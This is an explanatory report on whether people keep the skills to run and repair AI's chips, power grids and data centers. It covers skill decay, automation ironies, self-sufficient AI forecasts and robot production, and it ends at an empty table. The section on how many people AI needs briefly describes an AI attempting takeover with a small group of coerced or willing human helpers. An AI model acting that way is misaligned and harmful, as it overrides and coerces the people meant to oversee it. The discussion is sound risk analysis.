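# Human ability to maintain the chips, power and data centers that AI runs on

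## What AI runs on and who keeps it running

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs, such as chatbots, need specialized chips to run. Data centers house these chips and draw electricity from power grids. Factories make the chips using machines supplied by other firms. "AI infrastructure" means the chips, power systems and data centers, as well as the factories that make their parts.

People still design, build, run and repair most of the chips, power systems and data centers that AI runs on. AI systems are taking over parts of that work, from finding faults in machinery to laying out new chips. Engineers in older industries have already faced the question of whether people who hand a job to a machine keep the ability to do it themselves. If they lose that ability, and the machine fails or its owners want to switch it off, people will have to take over work they haven't practiced.

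### The physical chain behind one query

A question typed to an AI model goes to a server, a computer that holds several accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic AI needs) along with memory, power supplies and network links. Any of these parts can fail. One failed server hardly affects a single question, because software sends the request to another machine. Training a new model is more easily disrupted. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes training as thousands of accelerators working in step as a single system, so one faulty part can hold up the rest.

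Operators have the least time to react when the power fails. A server's own power supply stores enough charge to run it for a few hundredths of a second. Batteries in the building cover the next few minutes while diesel generators start. If the batteries have worn out or a switch sticks, the servers lose power before anyone can intervene.

A cooling failure does harm within minutes. Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers carry out of the building. Cruzes puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers. That is about as much power as ten electric kettles use. Racks in AI clusters now commonly exceed that limit, so operators have turned to liquid cooling, which can fail because of leaks, blocked channels or broken pumps. When the coolant stops flowing, the chips soon slow down or shut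 off to prevent damage.

A transformer outside the building steps the grid's high voltage down to a level the site can use. Its insulation ages slowly, and a good unit runs for decades with little attention. When a large one fails, though, the site loses that supply at once, and a replacement can take a year or more to arrive. The grid that feeds the transformer includes lines, circuit breakers and protective relays, and its operators have to match generation to demand from one second to the next. AI makes this harder because, according to Cruzes, single sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts and their demand swings quickly enough to threaten the grid's stability. The power plants that supply the grid have turbines, pumps and bearings that wear. If one plant goes offline, others can make up the lost power within seconds or minutes, provided the grid has reserves. A fuel shortage takes days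 or weeks to affect supply.

Chips also have a supply chain, and disruptions to it take much longer to affect data centers. Heat and current damage chips over years, and many owners replace theirs before they fail because newer ones do more work per watt. If no new chips arrived, today's data centers would keep running, but their stock of working chips would shrink each year. Chips are made in fabs, factories where silicon wafers go through hundreds of steps over several months. Valves, vacuum pumps and handling robots in a fab wear out, and a brief dip in voltage can ruin wafers in mid-process. If a fab stopped, the effect would reach data centers months later.

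The most advanced fabs depend in turn on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. Their mirrors and light sources degrade with use, so a fab's output would fall without spare parts and service, long before chatbot users noticed any effect.

People have time to respond when part of the system AI runs on fails slowly, but the parts that fail slowly also take the longest to rebuild. Cruzes makes this point about power, noting that companies can install computing equipment fairly quickly, while grids, substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer.

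### Five kinds of work

Keeping all this equipment going takes several kinds of labor, and a person can be expert in one and helpless in another.

| Work | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | Deciding what to make and how it should function | An engineer plans the circuits of a new accelerator |
| Operating | Running equipment from hour to hour | A grid dispatcher tells a power plant to raise its output as evening demand climbs |
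| Maintaining | Keeping working equipment in order | A field service engineer, employed by a machine's maker, replaces a dirty mirror in a lithography machine at the customer's fab |
| Restoring | Bringing equipment back after it fails | Grid crews carry out a black start: they restart a dead grid with no power from outside |
| Building anew | Making more of the equipment, or replacing what is lost | Workers wind the copper coils of a new transformer |

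These jobs offer different amounts of practice. A dispatcher operates the grid every working day, and a technician may change the same type of pump dozens of times a year, but a grid engineer can spend a whole career without performing a real black start. Building skills depend on orders, because a factory that stops winding transformers soon loses the workers who know how to wind them.

Owning the equipment doesn't guarantee any of these abilities. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty over AI, which depends on ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe the equipment, decide what to do, test the decision and act on it. But he would have AI agents do much of the deciding and digital twins (simulations of the equipment) do the testing, so a company could fully meet his standard even if its staff couldn't run the site by hand. Whether people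 can do the work themselves depends on what they know and how recently they have used that knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge and skill decay

Manuals record much of this work, but never all of it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have from practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. A technician who hears that a pump sounds wrong but cannot explain how is using tacit knowledge. Newcomers learn it by working beside someone who has it, so when the last practitioners of a trade retire, the trade loses knowledge that its documents will not replace.

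People who are still in the job can also lose a skill through lack of use, which is called skill decay. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to hand a task to an AI may be sensible and efficient, but the skill erodes as those decisions add up.

Researchers have measured the speed of decay in general terms. Winfred Arthur and colleagues, in a 1998 review, pooled 189 data points from 53 studies of people who had stopped practicing something. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits a simple curve to the trend:

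loss after *t* days = *A*(1 − *e*^(−*mt*))

Here *A* is the most that a person will eventually lose, and *m* sets how fast the loss approaches that maximum. The fitted half-life, the time in which half the eventual loss occurs, is about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. After 90 days without practice, a person would have undergone about 73 percent of the eventual loss in a cognitive skill and about 44 percent in a physical one. By these figures, skill at diagnosing faults would fade faster than skill at the physical work of repair.

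The half-lives don't measure how large *A* is, and they average over many unlike tasks, so the 48-day figure doesn't show how long a grid operator's skills last. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* also distinguishes lost competence from competence that a person still has but cannot readily access. A crew that still has its competence may need only a refresher course.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that users of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may never develop the basic skills an expert needs, including the knowledge to step in when automation fails. Refresher training can't help people who never learned the job. *AI as Teammate* treats the decay of existing skills as more tractable, because assessments reveal it and renewed practice remedies it. That is plausible in a medical school, where students are assessed regularly. But unless a power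 company sets up regular tests of its ability to handle a rare emergency, it may not discover that skills have decayed until the emergency happens.

*AI Debris* (2026) argues that organizations often expect their old abilities to return once they remove an AI system, but then find they are short of skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in their own judgment.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

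The classic account of how automation produces this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She looked at chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stood by in case of trouble. She argued that this arrangement undermines itself.

In her argument, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be hard and unusual, and they take skills that the operator used to maintain through the easy, everyday work that the computer now does.

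Bainbridge describes what happens when such an operator has to take over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like the novice. The operator then cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment earlier. By the time the operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual.

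Knowing the current state of the process also matters. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone just called in by an alarm has not had that preparation.

Watching the automation more closely is a poor remedy. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. The operator also has to judge the decisions of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than any person can. The company probably installed the computer because it does the job better.

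The loss of manual skill can stay hidden for a generation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. A plant might therefore look safe for years after it automates, until those people retire. The last irony she described is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest spending on training. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the pattern as a vicious cycle in which people gradually lose the skill to take over.

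Her argument rests on engineering practice and a handful of small studies, and she did not think it applied everywhere. A process that is cheap and simple to shut down can shut itself down automatically. Failures that unfold within seconds also need an automatic response. A technician can't be expected to catch a power dip that lasts a few hundredths of a second, for example. Where skill does matter, she suggested that operators take manual control for a short time each shift or practice on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that no one has thought of, so training for those has to teach general strategies.

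Her argument also assumes that a person remains the fallback, which was a safe assumption in 1983. An AI system that could also handle the rare cases would remove the contradiction she described and much of the reason for anyone to keep practicing.

### Where the worry comes from

Fiction writers worried about people losing the ability to maintain machines well before engineers did. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in separate rooms and a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. Its original designers left full directions before they died, and each of their successors has mastered a portion, but nobody understands the whole. The first faults are small, such as spoiled music and bath water that stinks. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus but eventually get used to the defects. Then the beds stop appearing, and the committee admits that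 the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Late in the collapse, the people of Sumatra are told to learn the workings of the central power station in France.

Forster foresaw two problems that matter for AI infrastructure, though his story is not evidence about real machines. Complete instructions may not be enough to repair a system, and a repair system can break down too.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the fear its modern name, "enfeeblement", in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) summarizes it as the danger that people gradually lose the know-how to maintain their own civilization and become, in Russell's phrase, "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines." In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell estimated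 that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and said they did it because they had to. If that need disappeared, he argued, the learning might decay very rapidly. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell imagines machines that hold back so that people stay capable, but he doubts that people would keep choosing such machines, because exertion is tiring.

Others have adapted the idea. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list enfeeblement among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely, partly because weakened people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies they had inherited. They want societies to track abilities such as numeracy, literacy and working memory. These measures are too general to detect the loss of a single trade, so a country could score well on all of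 them and have nobody who can restart its grid. Rousse disagrees with Russell about what is most at risk, and thinks it is people's capacity to care about things at all. Russell's version is more useful for keeping electrical transformers running, though people still have to care enough to hold practice drills.

The most recent version of the worry concerns political and economic power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) claim that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human labor and thought, and could serve them less well as they come to depend on them less. They also describe how skills could disappear early, because once a task looks likely to be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it and individuals have less reason to learn it. For example, a school-leaver who expects robots to be repairing power lines in ten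 years may choose another trade now, even if that work is never automated.

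## AI that maintains itself and people who no longer can

People could lose the ability to maintain AI infrastructure long before AI can maintain itself. A trade can die out while machines do only part of its work, leaving neither people nor machines able to do all of it.

### Two thresholds

One threshold is the point at which AI systems, and the machines they control, can run, repair and replace AI infrastructure with no people involved. The other is the point at which people can no longer do this without AI. Until people lose that ability, the infrastructure is human-maintainable, meaning people could keep it running and repair it with the AI switched off.

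Human-maintainable infrastructure can still use computers. No modern fab has ever run without them, so ordinary software and fixed control programs don't count as AI here. Output can also fall: a utility's staff could still maintain the grid even if they could deliver only half the usual power without AI. But people must be able to restore service soon enough to be useful. Engineers who needed five years to relearn how to restart a grid would be little help to a city without power.

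The two thresholds give four combinations.

| | People can manage without AI | People cannot manage without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cannot manage without people** | People do the upkeep and AI helps. They could switch the AI off and carry on at some cost. | Neither can manage alone. Losing either one stops the infrastructure. |
| **AI can manage without people** | Either could do the work, so each is a backup for the other. | AI does the upkeep, and people depend on it to continue. |

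In late 2026 the world is still in the top left box. No AI system can do the whole chain of work, from mining quartz to running fabs and repairing power lines, without people. Engineers designed most of today's grids, fabs and power plants before AI agents could do useful engineering work, and many of the people who ran them then still do. Single tasks may already have moved to another box. A company could check its own tasks by switching its AI off for a month, but hardly any would.

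The move to the top right box, where neither side can manage alone, could come first. AI has to cover every essential job to maintain itself, but people lose the ability to maintain the infrastructure as soon as they can no longer do one essential job that they can't work around. Suppose AI took over the settings of a grid's protective relays, the devices that cut off a faulty line, and the last engineers who understood those settings retired. People could no longer run that grid safely by themselves, and the AI would still need people to climb the poles. But people couldn't withhold that work without losing their own electricity.

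### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. The term refers to a population of AI systems, along with the chips, factories, power supply and robots supporting them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She offered it as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that some commentators already apply it to existing models.

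Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace worn-out equipment, probably by using robots in power plants and data centers. Making more copies would be harder. For a while they could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but after that they would need new hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips into them, and build data centers and power stations. Over longer periods the systems would also need substitutes for scarce materials and some protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

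An AI system might be able to do all this and still not be self-sufficient, because nobody had put it in charge. If people were still building and maintaining the power plants when they died, the AI might not get robots into place before the electricity failed. But Cotra thinks AI companies, fabs and their toolmakers would race to automate as soon as they could, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. She forecasts that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

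She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI that maintains itself exists. AI would do most of the research and robots would be common, but people would still do occasional tasks, and it would be unclear how replaceable they were.

Yamakawa (2024) had earlier estimated a far longer timescale in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. The paper lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without human help, a third of which concern maintaining hardware, such as self-repair, spare parts and the upkeep of semiconductor factories. Yamakawa asked several language models to rate the difficulty of each technology on a five-point scale, and concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century with the technology of the time, though human help could shorten that considerably. The list has held up better than the ratings, which are weak evidence about engineering because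 they are the opinions of 2024 chatbots.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single point, and a sector could be far short of it or far past it. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) sets out a scale with three points that apply to any sector. Machines reach adequacy when they can produce some output with no human help, however inefficiently. They reach parity when removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Computer chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner costs money without improving play.

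Her example is farming. If nobody could do farm work any more, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit still and output would fall by 100 percent. If farmers instead lost their machines and had to work like medieval peasants, yields would fall by well over 90 percent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other more productive. So machines can matter enormously to a sector without being adequate in it.

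Some symbols make it easier to compare her scale with the loss of human ability. Let *B* be a sector's output when people and AI work together, *M* its output with AI and machines alone, and *H* its output with people alone. Then:

- adequacy means *M* > 0
- parity means *M* > *H*
- supremacy means *M* > *B*
- the sector stops being human-maintainable when *H* = 0

The last condition doesn't depend on *M*, which is why Cotra's scale can't detect it. AI could be far from adequate in a sector that people could no longer run alone. But AI can reach parity partly because people get worse. If the AI that ran a group of data centers stopped improving when it was barely adequate, while the staff kept losing skill, *H* would eventually drop below *M*.

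Farming is also close to a real case of mutual dependence. Tractors need people to run them, and without tractors people would grow so little food that many would starve. Few find this alarming, because people know how to build and repair tractors. Mutual dependence becomes dangerous when people have also lost the skill to repair the machines they depend on.

Cotra notes that it would be hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy, since no one would bother to hand research over to AI that could only just do it. Likewise, a grid company has no reason to send its staff home to find out whether the machines could keep the grid running, even poorly, and it has little more reason to switch the machines off to find out whether the staff could.

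Cotra mainly tracks two sectors, AI research and AI production. By production she means the whole chain of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants. She expects research to be automated first. In Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that the resulting AI systems would learn new skills from much less data, so automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots for it to control.

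### The argument over robot bodies

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who runs the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this last stage will take far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, he and Cotra start from forecasts decades apart. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

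Lee reasons from robots he has covered. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship, a delivery company, was using small wheeled robots to bring people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mix of reliability work, human labor for upkeep and thin margins. Self-driving cars took a similar course. A decade ago, the software of Waymo, the robotaxi company, handled about 99 percent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

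Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use because of their software rather than their hardware. If she is right, better AI would make the robots that factories already produce much more useful, and the question would become how many of them the AI needed.

Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely in many directions. Picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which is harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot on touch because they lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels. She also gave the usual answer that robots can make up for a missing sense with a different one, as self-driving cars do when they supplement their cameras with lidar and radar.

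Lee worries about repair at least as much as dexterity. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. When Cotra asked whether one could simply extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year, Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as output grows, but said a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not pay for itself at any volume. He estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

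Cotra replied that AI need not depend on robots like these. Very capable AI could direct laboratory work toward tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee didn't rule that out but thought it might take decades. Today's industry offers little evidence either way about such machines, so the robot question is the one that evidence can help answer.

### If every chip worker vanished

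Lee then asked how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the fabs if everyone employed in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks stayed. He thinks it could well take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. AI systems left with the fabs might struggle just as much.

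Cotra answered that chipmakers stand to profit from automating what those workers do, so by then someone would have trained AI on the workers' know-how. Cotra also said that AI may become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first answer works for AI but is bad for people. If AI systems learn the settings from the workers and then do the work for a generation, the knowledge ends up in the AI. Switching the AI off would then have the same effect as losing the workers in Lee's story, and the rest of humanity would have to restart from the same textbooks. Even a fully staffed fab would be in trouble if none of its staff had ever set up the machines.

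Nobody has measured how long such a restart would take. "Decades" is Lee's intuition, and he said he doesn't know the chip industry well. The disappearance in the thought experiment is also far more sudden than anything likely to happen, since retirements leave time to notice a shortage. But the experiment is useful for identifying what matters, which is how much a sector depends on knowledge held only by the people, or the AI systems, now doing the work.

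### How many people AI needs

Cotra also suggested a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, at which AI would still need people's physical labor but not their expertise. Unskilled workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would watch what they saw and tell them what to do. Lee accepted that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

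In such a world, neither AI nor people could maintain the equipment alone. The AI couldn't do the physical work, and people wouldn't know how the equipment worked. A data center technician would replace the right part because the AI told her to, and she couldn't carry on if its instructions stopped. A policymaker whose warning sign was a self-sufficient AI would miss this stage, because the AI would still need people.

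Cotra finds it plausible that an AI population could get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee expects it would need tens of millions of people, because the work is so spread out. A machine may do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there for the other 1 percent, and the same is true of each logging site and telephone pole.

Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain, count the people and robots at each step, and repeat the count over time. She thinks the number of people needed becomes especially worrying once it falls to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced or willing helpers could then be enough for an AI system trying to take over.

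Her count of the people keeping AI running would not distinguish engineers from workers following an AI's instructions through earpieces. A second count would have to record how many of them could do their jobs with the AI switched off.

### What robots and AI can do in late 2026

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, since the robots could do little useful work. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 industrial robot arms that year, which do useful work, but their output was doubling only about every eight years.

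Denain and Rivière also asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became useful enough to replace manual workers. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's 2026 output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion and that robots don't yet help much in building more robots.

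Those figures show why Lee cares so much about durability. Once production levels off, the number of robots at work equals yearly output multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If factories made ten million robots a year and each lasted ten years, the workforce would be 100 million. If each lasted one year, it would never exceed 10 million, which is probably too few to replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess unless each robot did several people's work.

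Hands are still the part of a robot most likely to break. In *人形机器人的寿命短板*, a July report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 彭 (2026) quotes a manager at a robot company who said that some hands bought from a supplier failed after lifting five-kilogram objects about 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles under load. A research manager at Geek+, which makes warehouse robots, said that its robots grasp things 8,000 to 10,000 times a day and that hands from the leading makers last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months of use. Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer, but they can't handle the variety of goods in a large warehouse.

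Prices for humanoid robot hands are falling faster than their reliability is improving. In July, Liao (2026) reported in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* that the prices of high-precision parts were harder to bring down. In September, Li (2026) found in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* that much of the humanoid industry was still losing money even as it raised output. In October, Wang (2026) reported in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that developers had yet to show that hands with several fingers could do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

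AI research has sped up more than almost anyone forecast. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI may have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster to produce that doubling, because computing power for experiments doesn't grow to match. Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

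This supports Cotra's side on intelligence. It is weaker evidence against Lee's position, because he had already said that the necessary intelligence might exist within ten years but the robots would not. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is between people who all expect very capable AI soon but differ over how quickly it will change the physical world. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a mathematical model in which AI research is self-reinforcing but physical infrastructure still limits how much of the result anyone can deploy. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, takes a middle position. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed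 in 2027.

The gap between when AI can do the thinking and when robots can do the physical work matters more for human skill than either date does. Much infrastructure maintenance is white-collar work, such as designing chips, diagnosing faults, planning repairs and dispatching power. If AI masters these jobs in the next few years while robot hands still wear out in weeks, people will keep the physical tasks and give up much of the thinking. Most likely, neither AI nor people will then be able to keep the infrastructure running without the other.

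### The loop that makes it hard to go back

None of this proves that people will lose the skills, since a person can keep an ability that a machine also has. The case that they will lose them has four premises:

1. Owners hand work to AI because it is cheaper or faster.
2. People who stop doing the work lose the skill, and employers train few successors.
3. Engineers redesign equipment around AI operation.
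4. Going back to human operation therefore costs more each year.

As it gets harder to go back to human maintenance, owners become more willing to hand the next task to AI, and the process repeats even if no one intends the result.

Competition pushes people to hand work over to AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers, for example, already rely on AI to find and patch flaws because attackers can use AI to find them. Lee doubts that owners will hand over everything. He expects specialized machines to do 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person to do the rest, since a robot that could manage the last few percent would cost more than the wages it saved. He is also unsure that automating a fab's remaining staff would save money, because most routine work there is probably automated already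 and staffing may not limit output. Collier points out that a shortage of trained staff does hold back new fabs in the United States, which gives chipmakers a reason to automate besides saving on wages.

Lee may well be right about the last few percent of tasks, but doing them doesn't preserve the skills needed for the other 95 percent. Somebody who carries boxes of parts to a robot isn't learning to do what the robot does. Bainbridge made the same point about the tasks that automation leaves to people, though she expected those tasks to be hard. Lee's objection is stronger when the person's remaining job is to repair the machine, because a repairer has to understand it. How much skill survives depends on whether the AI also takes over the diagnosis and leaves the repairer only the manual work.

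One objection to the claim about lost skill and missing successors is that the AI boom is raising demand for electricians and other trades, so more people are learning to wire buildings. But growth in one trade doesn't replenish another, and a country could have a record number of electricians and very few people who can configure a substation without software help. Employers can also slow the loss of skill with drills and simulators. Researchers can test whether ordinary work with an AI assistant reduces skill in the first place, and studies of fault-finding have begun to do so.

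Redesign has the least evidence behind it, and Lee's remarks contain the best objection. He suggested that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people might redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. People could turn those knobs too. Humanoid robots are useful because they fit stairs, tools and control panels made for human bodies, so a world full of them would stay fairly easy for people to operate.

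That objection depends on humanoid robots becoming the main type used, and Lee himself expects cheaper, specialized machines to do most of the work. A robot bolted to the floor needs no walkway, lighting or control panel that a person can use. Software can also make equipment impossible for people to operate, even if the physical controls stay the same. If an AI controller adjusts thousands of settings every second, and engineers narrow the safety margins because it can, a person at the old control panel would be too slow to take over.

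Going back may not get harder every year. Skill decay levels off, so someone who hasn't done a job for six years may be hardly worse at it than after five. AI could also help retrain people, as long as the owners started while the AI still worked. Going back can also be partial, since a company that distrusted its newest AI could return to last year's software and keep most of the benefits.

Retirement keeps removing people who can do a job by hand until none are left. Suppose careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread, and a company stops training people to do a job by hand. A quarter of those who once did it will have left after ten years, half after twenty, and all after forty, leaving no one to teach a refresher course. Companies replace equipment on a similar timescale, and each replacement removes another machine that people knew how to run. The infrastructure also keeps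 growing, so a staff that could once run ten data centers by hand might have to take over a hundred. Going back to last year's software helps if the newest model is faulty, but not if people need to do without AI altogether.

A company could stop most of this loss of skill by training a few apprentices each year to do the work by hand, on equipment kept for training. The program would cost money every year, and rivals without one would have lower costs until their AI failed.

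## Finding faults with an AI assistant

AI assistants now help technicians work out what is wrong with a broken machine. A technician who relies on one could keep replacing the right parts for years without noticing that she can no longer diagnose a fault by herself.

### How a technician narrows down a fault

Suppose a sensor shows that the coolant reaching a row of servers is too warm. The technician considers possible causes, such as a clogged filter, a worn pump or a faulty sensor, and picks a test to tell them apart. If a second thermometer shows that the coolant is cold, the sensor is wrong. If the coolant really is warm, she measures the pressure on both sides of the filter, and an unusually large drop points to a clog. She changes the filter and runs the system again to check that the temperature falls. The check matters because an underlying problem, such as a corroding pipe upstream,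 may have clogged the filter and will soon clog the new one.

A well-chosen test can save a lot of time. Suppose a signal enters a chain of 16 parts but doesn't come out the other end because one part is broken, and each part is equally likely to be the broken one. A technician who starts at the beginning and checks the signal after each part may need 15 tests, and will need between eight and nine on average. If she first checks after the eighth part, she rules out half the chain with one test. By continuing to halve the remaining parts, she finds the fault on the fourth test. With *N* parts, halving takes about log₂ *N* tests, so a chain of 1,024 parts needs only ten.

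In real machines, some parts fail far more often than others. If one of the 16 caused half of all breakdowns, testing it first would cut the average from four tests to about three. Some tests also take longer than others. Reading a gauge takes seconds, while opening a sealed pump may take an hour. Two parts can fail together, or a fault can come and go. Technicians learn which parts to suspect by working on the same type of machine for years, and much of what they learn is tacit.

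*Chat-Debugging* (2026) follows a student using an AI model to debug circuits. It cites an estimate that some electronics engineers spend over 40 percent of their time troubleshooting.

### What a maintenance copilot takes over

A maintenance copilot is an AI assistant that suggests diagnoses and repair steps to a technician. In March 2025 the German engineering company Siemens (2025) announced one for Senseye, its software for predicting machine failures. The basic package offers repair guidance and help with troubleshooting, and the larger one adds automated diagnostics. Siemens said that its first pilots cut the time spent on reactive maintenance (repairs after something has broken) by an average of 25 percent, but it didn't explain how it measured this.

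Aquant says its assistant for field technicians helps with more of the diagnosis. When the cause isn't obvious, the assistant uses past cases to suggest questions that help find it. A technician whose hands are full can phone in and follow spoken instructions. Together, the two products cover most of the reasoning needed to diagnose a fault.

| Step | What a copilot can do | What the technician still does |
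|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Monitor sensor data | Notice sounds, smells and leaks that no sensor records |
| Possible causes | Draw up a list from manuals and past cases | Judge whether the list fits this machine |
| Separating test | Suggest the next question or measurement | Take the measurement |
| Repair | Give instructions step by step | Do the physical work |
| Check | Watch the readings after the repair | Restart the machine and look it over |

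Software that predicts failures also gives technicians less practice at diagnosing faults. If it works, technicians replace parts before they break and see fewer unexplained breakdowns. The breakdowns they still see are the ones the software missed, which is the pattern Bainbridge described in automated plants.

AI models don't yet diagnose faults reliably enough to replace a technician's judgment. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested 12 models on a simulated espresso machine with one of nine faults. Each model received readings from eight sensors and guessed the fault. If it was wrong, it chose an action, such as descaling the machine, and one sensor to read before guessing again. Guessing at random without repeating a wrong answer would take five turns on average. The most efficient model averaged 1.74 turns, but even the most accurate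 one named the right fault on its first try in only 61 percent of cases.

The models did worst when their first guesses varied a lot between runs, a sign of uncertainty. The average then rose to 4.85 turns, hardly better than guessing, in the cases where a technician would most want help. McCabe and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But general ability wasn't a good guide to performance in their test, where Claude 5 Sonnet took more turns than the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

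People who work with machines can be poor at diagnosis too. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested practitioners on faults in air-handling units and chillers, which cool large buildings. Those who said they had experience with the equipment got 44 percent of the air-handling questions and 42 percent of the chiller questions right. Leading AI models correctly answered many of the questions these people missed, although the models seemed better at recognizing the vocabulary of fault reports than at reasoning about causes. So some of the skill that copilots might erode was never widespread, and a site where only a few specialists have it could lose it when they retire.

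### How quickly an unused skill fades

Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, and her colleagues have measured what happens to technical skills that people rarely use. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments in which 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. They had to complete at least 13 steps, such as setting a valve and waiting for a tank to fill, in the right order within three or four minutes. After two hours of training they could do this without a manual. They tried again two weeks later, and some had a half-hour refresher in between.

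The table shows the plant's average output, in liters of purified gas, for students who had no refresher and for those who practiced the start-up again.

| Version of the task | No refresher, after training | No refresher, two weeks later | Practice refresher, after training | Practice refresher, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
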